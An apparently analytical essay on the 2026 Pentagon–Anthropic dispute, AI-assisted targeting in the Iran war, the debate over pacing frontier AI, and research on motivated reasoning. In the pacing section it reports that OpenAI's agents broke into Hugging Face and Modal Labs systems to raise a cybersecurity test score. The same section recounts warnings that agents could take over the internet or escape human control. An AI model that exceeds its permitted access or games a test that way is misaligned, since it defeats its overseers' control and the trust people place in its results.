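The military has better reasons to hurry than most institutions. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from trucks and quickly drove away. Coalition aircraft hunted the launchers for weeks, but a later Air Force survey found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed any. On 25 February a Scud hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. Software that could spot a launcher and match it with the nearest aircraft within minutes might have saved them. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance* calls this kind of benefit "decision advantage", and the advantage matters most against a rival with similar software.

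Buying equipment slowly can also get troops killed. In February 2005 Marine commanders in Iraq asked for trucks that could survive roadside bombs, but Defence Secretary Robert Gates didn't make such trucks the department's top purchasing priority until May 2007. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported in 2025 that major weapons programmes took almost 12 years on average to deliver a first version. That is too slow for AI models, which companies replace every few months. Annett and Giordano (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, thinks the military has long used too little AI.

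Much of this delay protects budgets more than people. The American Covid vaccine programme saved most of its time by risking money early, and it kept the large trials. Hegseth's list of blockers groups tests with contracts, hiring and data-sharing, but the Pentagon could speed up the other three and leave the tests alone. The Scud and truck examples are good evidence for faster reactions and purchases, but they offer little evidence on whether to skip a safety test.

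### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a military contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to prevent prohibited uses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

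In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats conflict, because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

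Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He objected to surveillance because AI makes possible things that lawmakers never considered. For example, American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and an AI could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. So mass surveillance could be lawful, and a contract that allowed every lawful use wouldn't rule it out.

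The Pentagon's spokesman said the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons without human involvement, according to a Fox News story carried by the radio station WFMD. The Pentagon's main reply was that the law and the country's elected leaders, not a supplier, should limit what the armed forces do. This argument is serious because nobody elected Amodei, and if every contractor added its own moral terms, commanders would have to remember which model they could use for what. Michael, who wrote the memo justifying the designation, added that a hostile company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a war.

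Michael cited two incidents. In the first, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. In the second, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. Judge Rita Lin found that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to the operation, and that Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down a model once the military had it. The instruction to call is more troubling, because people could die during an attack while the department waited for a company to answer. The two sides could have solved that problem by agreeing on exceptions in advance. They were still exchanging drafts, and on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

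On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. The war with Iran began the next day, and Claude was still part of the software that American forces used to find targets.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Lin ruled for the company on almost every claim in the San Francisco case. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left distrust of the company as the government's only justification. Lin stressed that the department was free to buy AI from someone else.

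The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government, and in April it refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains vital AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to consider keeping Claude a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk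 designation of Anthropic* (2026).

In January Hegseth told the department to accept the risk of imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. By March the department was citing unpredictability, which is a kind of imperfect alignment, as a reason to remove a working model from its systems during a war. Its lawyers could answer that an unpredictable model is tolerable if it comes from a supplier they trust. But Anthropic wanted the limit on autonomous weapons because Claude was unreliable, so the company and the two judges had much the same worry.

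On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. In the meantime, one designation is unlawful and the other stands.

### Maven and the strike on Minab

The targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It then identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes a plan, including which weapons to use, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven cuts hours or days of planning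 to minutes.

Maven and Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, or one every 86 seconds, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, helping to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

On the same day, 28 February, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The building had once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2016 a wall separated it from the compound, according to an Amnesty International analysis that Air Force Times cites. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the building got separate entrances at about the same time, and that Google Earth showed a play area by 2017. The school had its own website.

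The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note about them. The people choosing targets never saw it, partly because the military's systems weren't connected. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, they also had more to check than usual because officials had added hundreds of locations to possible target lists in the weeks before the war.

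Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the strike. Semafor's sources blamed people, and in March officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. In September Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's own review, listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI as causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that investigation, but its headline mentions only AI. According to a September report in Outlook India, Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

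The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its findings. Lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April, according to KEYT. Senators demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections (Common Dreams, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026), and Newsweek reported that they were still unpublished on 26 November. Until the Pentagon publishes them, the public has to rely largely on unnamed officials, some of whom may have reasons to blame the software or protect it.

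Nothing made public so far links the January memorandum to the strike. Hegseth had issued it only seven weeks earlier, and the mistake in the military's records was years old.

### Which limits would have cost speed

Outdated records can cause this kind of disaster without any AI. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had relied on old maps. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead, even though planners in that war were handling far fewer than a thousand targets a day.

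Even so, a faster pace leaves less time to catch mistakes unless more people are checking. If 1,000 targets arrive in 24 hours, a hypothetical staff of 100 analysts working around the clock could give each target about 2.4 hours of one analyst's time. Ten analysts could give each about 14 minutes. The staff cuts and the speed that Bloomberg's sources describe would therefore have left less time to check each target together than either would have alone. Software like Maven can make targeting safer if commanders use the time it saves to check targets, and more dangerous if they use it to strike more of them.

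The limits in dispute differ a great deal in what they cost:

| Limit | When it would slow an operation | Could it have stopped the Minab strike? |
|---|---|---|
| No mass surveillance of Americans | Never, in a strike abroad | No |
| No fully autonomous weapons | When people react too slowly, as against a swarm of drones | Not if a person approved the target |
| Calling the supplier for an exception | Whenever a commander needs one in battle | No |
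| Comparing old and recent images of a building | Rarely, if analysts do it in advance | Quite possibly |
| The same check on a mobile launcher | Often, and the launcher may escape | Not relevant |

Anthropic's two limits would probably have made no difference at Minab, because press accounts describe people reviewing the targets. A routine comparison of new and old images would have been more useful. Semafor reports that without one, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target, and it's unclear whether anyone asked for it. Unlike a Scud launcher, a school doesn't move, and officials had spent several years developing possible targets in Iran, so analysts could have made the comparison long before the war without delaying any strikes.

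This check is also hard to dismiss as an outside constraint. The laws of war require armed forces to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and that duty still applies under a contract that allows any lawful use. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that American forces' reliance on outdated intelligence shows they failed to take such precautions.

A commander could reply that intelligence is never completely up to date, and that surprise helps a great deal on the first day, before the enemy moves its people and weapons. That is a good reason to strike the most urgent targets at once, but a weaker reason to include a building whose file nobody has checked recently. How much it matters to hold such targets back also depends on the enemy. Losing a day might matter a lot against China, but Iran was far weaker than the United States, and it's hard to see how leaving one building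 near a naval base until the second day would have changed the war.

AI could also speed up the check, since software can compare two satellite images or look for a school's website much faster than an analyst can. Hegseth already wants monthly figures on how fast the department deploys AI, and he could also ask what share of the buildings on its target lists someone has checked against recent images.

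## The 2026 dispute over slowing frontier AI

While Hegseth was trying to get the newest commercial models to the armed forces within 30 days, several of the companies that make them began asking to slow down. OpenAI had cited China in March 2025 when it asked for relief from state AI laws, but in November 2026 its founders argued for shared limits on how capable AI may become. The objection that the country couldn't risk the delay came mainly from President Trump and his advisers.

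### From the July letter to the September essay

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Its AI agents had also got into the systems of another company, Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI paused its model training.

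A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without halting development. The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In a statement of support quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI placed that need "at some point in the future".

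In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that AI might soon exceed human control. He told television interviewers that developers were building a mind "without understanding what it wants", and he hoped Chinese developers would agree to some "mutual slowing" (Superville and Tang).

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that the time to slow down had come. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident. It did little damage, but he feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

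1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

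An open letter called for a pause in 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to learn to control dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, so researchers can learn from them. He wrote that if pacing gained "even an extra year or two" before AI became critically capable, and researchers used the time well, they could greatly reduce the risk.

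Amodei argues that a month of delay now reduces the risk of disaster more than it would have in 2023. Bostrom's case for a short, late pause rests on the same idea. It's plausible that delay helps more now, but Amodei doesn't say how large the risk is or how much a year's delay would reduce it.

### Trump's replies and the White House accord

Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the general direction of Amodei's plan. The next day, Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead. He accepted that there could be guardrails, but blamed "negative forces" for raising things that "won't happen", and suggested that winning would help with the risks.

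These replies are independent of each other. If the dangers are imaginary, a slowdown prevents nothing, so there is no need to mention China. If they are real, Trump's case depends on the other two claims.

Trump soon called the campaign for a slowdown a conspiracy that helps China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China (Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). The Chinese suspicion has some basis, because Amodei wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while asking it to cooperate. The two accusations show how hard it would be to win support for an agreement in either country.

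David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, told the AI companies that if they didn't want to build superintelligence, they could simply agree not to. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says a technology is too dangerous and keeps building it. The companies can reply that competitors who agree to limit their output may break antitrust law, which is why Amodei asks for government support in his second step. That excuses them from making a pact, but each company can still take precautions on its own. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks also suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

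House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted some safety measures but feared that losing the lead to China would threaten national security. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted to slow down. Neither specified what Congress should do. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump described as "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies agreed to let auditors check whether their AI systems work as intended, and to try to stop those systems from hacking into others, according to The Straits Times'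 *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord mentions future laws only vaguely. Amodei called it "a start", and Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

The accord covers part of Amodei's first step but does not limit how fast companies develop AI. It addresses the Hugging Face incident better than recursive self-improvement, because an auditor can report that a company is moving too fast but cannot make it slow down.

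Trump also discussed AI with President Xi Jinping. After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (November 2026) noted that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. A hotline could keep an accident from becoming a confrontation, but neither country has promised to slow down.

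### The statements of 30 November

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, leaders of the main AI companies called for limits within hours of one another. According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. They warned that humans might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it far exceeded human understanding. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global agreement that humans must always control AI.

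Amodei wants a federal law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and lets the government block dangerous training as well as releases. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. The wait is meant to prevent a chain in which each AI builds the next without people understanding what is happening.

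Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also postponed the main training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the models' alignment and protect them from theft. No incident prompted the delay, and the company said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

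Outside researchers quickly estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026) used a model built by his organisation, the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
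|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60–90) | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

The delays come from applying the wait to each new model. The waits don't simply add up, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures are medians with wide ranges, and his estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Both sets of results come from the same model, so their close agreement is weak confirmation.

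Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because six weeks may cost Anthropic a good deal of business without slowing the field much while research continues at Anthropic and its competitors. That is a reason to want a rule for every company and to avoid judging a safety measure by how much it costs the company that adopts it.

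### Who would gain from the rules

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which a powerful industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that large companies, especially those that sell only one family of models, can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many small companies that customise models for businesses can't.

The arithmetic supports him. The $25 million that Scott Alexander allowed for testing is trivial compared with the cost of a frontier model, but it would add 10% to the cost of a $250 million training run. A company that adapts dozens of models for its customers would be even worse off if each model needed its own assessment. But Amodei's proposal concerns frontier models, and most of those customised systems are far from the frontier. A law could also apply its main requirements only to large companies, as SB 53 does.

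VandeHei and Allen reply instead that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, particularly ones people can download and strip of their safeguards. This makes the exemption harder to defend. If small models are dangerous enough to need the same tests, the law will impose the costs Sacks describes. Otherwise it can exempt them, and most of his objection no longer applies. The difficult cases are in between, such as a start-up that cheaply improves a downloadable model until it nearly matches frontier models.

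In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) distrusts Amodei for a different reason. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. In his view, every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic, because the company wants the government to make its competitors adopt practices it already follows. Karpf wrote that Anthropic wasn't worried enough to postpone its stock market debut. Its shares began trading on 19 November.

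Amodei's technical reason for thinking a pause made little sense in 2023 was that researchers could learn little from the models of the time. A critic could add that Anthropic was behind OpenAI then and that a pause might have kept it behind, but that doesn't affect whether his reason was right.

Karpf's most useful criticism concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept those supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator whose access depends on the company has much less power. Pay is also a problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff around them will eventually apply to join the company. He thinks the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the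 energy company that it audited and whose accounting fraud it failed to stop.

The November essay partly addresses this by proposing evaluators with a legal right of access, testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and a government power to block models. It also goes well beyond the draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in October. The essay is only an outline, though, so the version Anthropic lobbies for in Congress will be better evidence of its intentions.

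The waiting period doesn't fit Karpf's pattern well. Anthropic's 14-day version applies to models that advance the frontier, and a law written the same way would mostly hold back the company in front, which by Karpf's account is Anthropic. A company close behind could use the wait to catch up.

### The lead that Amodei wants to keep

Amodei also uses the version of the argument about rivals. He thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In November he again rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic likewise writes, in a paper on how the competition might look in 2028, that democracies must lead in AI. So Amodei and Trump agree that losing the lead would be very bad, but disagree about how much of it the United States can safely give up.

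Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long. Amodei mentions AI-driven drones as a way China could dominate democracies. But drones also need factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers, which a slightly better model doesn't supply.

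Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself, because he warns that AI could escape human control but seems to assume that Chinese AI will obey the government. This criticism is only partly fair. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI, and that if they kept control, China could dominate other countries militarily. However, he gives no argument for the claim about military dominance. Aschenbrenner does, based on a sudden jump in capability that outweighs factories and everything else, but anyone who relies on that jump also has to accept the dangers that come with it. Like Katzke and Futerman, Bauschard worries that an overwhelming American lead could provoke China, perhaps into moving against Taiwan.

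The size of the lead is also a problem for Amodei. He hopes to gain a year or two for safety research, but if American companies are only six to nine months ahead, under his own rule they can't slow down by that much unless China slows down too or export controls widen the gap first. His third step, cooperation with authoritarian governments, is therefore necessary to his plan, although he says countries need not take the steps in strict order. Lifland makes a similar criticism of the November essay, which he thinks implies that the United States could make the risk very small largely by slowing down at home.

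### What a 60 to 90 day wait would have to achieve

Suppose that Congress imposes a 60-day wait on American companies alone, and that the wait delays superintelligence by the 126 days Gould and Bostock estimate. As before, the invented values are 100 for a disaster and 40 for a rival's win, and the final gap between the countries is equally likely to fall anywhere from a one-year Chinese lead to a two-year American lead.

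The delay then raises China's chance of winning by about 11.5 percentage points, a loss of 4.6 units. Postponing the benefits loses about 0.35 more, if 100 units represent a century of benefits. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of disaster by about 5 percentage points. If China delayed for as long and its chance of winning stayed the same, the required reduction would be only 0.35 points.

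How much risk the wait would remove is much harder to say. Amodei's "year or two" offers a starting point. Suppose that 18 extra months would halve the risk, at a steady rate. Then 126 days would remove about 15% of it:

| Risk of disaster without the wait | Cut from the wait | Worthwhile if only American companies wait? | Worthwhile if China waits too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3 points | No | No, narrowly |
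| 5% | 0.7 points | No | Yes |
| 20% | 2.9 points | No | Yes |
| 50% | 7.4 points | Yes | Yes |

The delay to AI's benefits matters little here, and people who disagree about almost everything else could accept that. On Bostrom's numbers, too, cutting the risk from AI by less than one percentage point, from a starting level of 20%, would be enough to offset the deaths during a delay of this length. The disagreement is about how dangerous the technology is and how dangerous China is.

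An opponent who thinks the risk of disaster is 2% can easily argue against an American law, because no safety measure can cut a 2% risk by 5 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% has to consider China more carefully. In that row, the delay is worthwhile if it raises China's chance of winning by less than about 6.5 points. A person who is confident that the American lead will stay at six to nine months could believe the increase would be that small, since a delay of about four months would use up only roughly half to two-thirds of the lead, though that would leave little for another pause later.

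Specialists disagree widely about the risk itself. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in November that AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). Mowshowitz also describes many sceptics. If Christiano is right, even a law that binds only Americans might be worth having, but it would need to take effect very soon.

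The steady rate in the table could also be too low or too high. The wait comes just after a company has trained a new model, and researchers can use it to examine the model before it helps design its successor. Those weeks may therefore be unusually valuable for safety. But the company can also spend them improving its products with the previous model. A law could make safety work more likely by requiring evaluators to finish particular tests before the wait ends.

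The last column depends on an agreement that would be hard to verify, because satellite images can't show whether a company is using its newest model for research. China would have to admit inspectors, or both sides would have to settle for a limit that is easier to observe, such as a cap on total computing power.

Some critics think the wait is much too short. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown lasting many years. But if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he too would accept the rival version of the argument and have the United States resume development, as slowly as it could without losing.

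In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects that Anthropic won't adopt even the 60-day wait unless its competitors do. He compares the 14-day version to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent it, whatever others do. The inequality can't settle this objection because it compares a constraint with no constraint, so a 14-day wait could satisfy it and still be far worse than a longer stop.

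### Where things stood in December 2026

VandeHei and Allen reported that by 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the response outside Anthropic to Amodei's proposals as chilly. The White House accord was still voluntary, and the talks with China had produced no limit on the pace of development.

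Congress may become more receptive. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, although Trump could still veto a bill. Anthropic plans to start training its next generation of models the same month, unless it decides it needs more time.

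## How to tell a sound case for speed from motivated reasoning

In the dispute over pacing, each side questioned the other's motives. Trump suspected a conspiracy, Sacks thought the companies were writing rules to suit themselves, and Karpf noticed that Amodei's proposals would all help Anthropic. Some people in such disputes may be lying, but motivated reasoning is probably more common. It means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Someone who does this is sincere, so examining their argument is more useful than asking whether they believe it.

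### What the experiments found

Kunda's 1990 research review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, concluded that people can't simply believe whatever they like. They try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. The bias comes from searching their memories for facts and rules that support the conclusion, without realising that a different goal would have led them to different ones. They might even justify opposite conclusions on different occasions. So a motivated argument can consist entirely of true statements, and its main fault may be that it leaves out evidence the person never looked for.

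Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. In each pair, one student played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. They had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. Before bargaining, they guessed how much a judge who had read the same file awarded, and they were rewarded for close guesses. The judge had awarded $30,560. On average the plaintiffs guessed about $21,800 more than the defendants, and nine of 26 pairs failed to settle.

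After reading the file, the other 23 pairs also had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The gap between their guesses fell to about $4,700, and only one pair failed to settle. In earlier work, simply telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

The bias seems to arise partly while people read. In a 1995 experiment with the same kind of dispute, pairs settled more often if they learned which side they were on after reading the file instead of before. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated that experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. They considered the replication successful, although their Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. It would be unwise to rely on the size of the original result.

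In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied how people react to unwelcome news, as Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes. They told participants that they were testing for a dangerous enzyme deficiency, and had each person put saliva on a strip of paper. They told some that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People soon accepted the result when no change meant good news, but when it meant bad news they watched the strip for longer and were more likely to test themselves again.

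Some of that extra checking may have been reasonable, because a person who feels healthy has reason to doubt a test that indicates illness. Kunda reports that critics in the 1970s similarly attributed many supposed effects of motivation to people's earlier beliefs. An American official who has long believed that China is racing to superintelligence can likewise ask for good evidence before changing their mind. But the official's doubts about contrary evidence should shrink as more of it builds up.

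The benefit version of the argument for speed is an appeal to the greater good. In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) tested whether people make such appeals selectively. They first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should matter when deciding whether to harm someone for the greater good, and 87% said race should not. Then 88 other students read about someone who throws a man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. In one version, the man was Tyrone Payton and the 100 people were members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other, he was Chip Ellsworth III and they were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra.

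Liberal students were more willing to endorse the greater good when it required the death of Chip, whose name suggests a white man. More conservative students showed no reliable difference. A second experiment, in which 176 people considered a scenario about an overcrowded lifeboat, had the same result. But conservatives accepted the unintended killing of civilians more readily when the civilians were Iraqi than when they were American, while liberals showed no significant difference.

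When people read both versions of a dilemma one after the other, liberals were biased in their first answer and then stuck to it for the second. Apparently they thought they were applying a general principle. This suggests checking someone's use of a principle by giving them a second case where it leads to a conclusion they don't want.

These effects were modest, and the main results of the first two experiments only just reached statistical significance. Other evidence for self-serving beliefs is weaker. In a "corruption game" study published in 2015, players who could take more of a partner's money were more likely to believe that the partner had acted unfairly, but a later experiment with the same basic design found no such bias. The research as a whole supports the idea that motives influence judgement, but nobody can use it to calculate how biased a particular senator or chief executive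 is.

### Does talk of a race persuade people?

There is little experimental evidence on whether talk of a race makes people oppose AI regulation. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports the closest test, in which some Americans read a short article urging heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China. The article barely changed their views on military AI or on cooperation with China. Another article, which quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a catastrophic war, cut support for military AI investment by 27%. But everyone, including the comparison group, had first read that an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of that idea. None of its questions covered safety rules.

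*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) provides more direct evidence about the version of the argument that appeals to AI's benefits. In its experiment with 2,142 Americans, a positive message about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation.

Polls show that many people value a U.S. lead in AI and still want rules. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that most Americans consider this leadership important, though Pew Research Center (2026) found less concern, with 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats calling it important. Yet in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial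 Intelligence*, showed voters an unattributed statement by Sacks about cutting red tape to help American companies win. 35% agreed and 21% disagreed, so many had no firm view. The institute that published their survey had campaigned against preemption, which is a reason to read its questions carefully.

### Six signs

If motivated people stop searching once they have enough support, their arguments will tend to lack the parts that could have counted against them. These are the gaps to look for in an argument for speed:

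- The speaker states no marginal effect. They say how much depends on AI, but not how many days the rule would cost or how far it would change the rival's chances.
- The argument would defeat any constraint at all, including ones the speaker supports.
- The premise survives its own refutation. When evidence turns up against it, the speaker finds a new reason for the same policy or explains the evidence away.
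- The speaker ignores cheaper ways to gain speed, especially ones that would inconvenience their allies.
- The speaker names no condition for slowing down, such as a test result or a size of lead.
- The same premise supports opposite policies, depending on which one suits the speaker.

One sign of motivated reasoning that is easy to check is the use of the same argument against very different policies. An argument that works equally well against a break-up, a privacy law and a safety test can't depend much on what any of them would do. In April 2018 a photographer captured the notes Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, took to a Senate hearing about personal data. If anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, he planned to reply that this would strengthen Chinese companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces such arguments from then to recent campaigns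 against AI rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, has found that the loudest proponents of the AI arms race idea came mainly from that industry and the American defence establishment.

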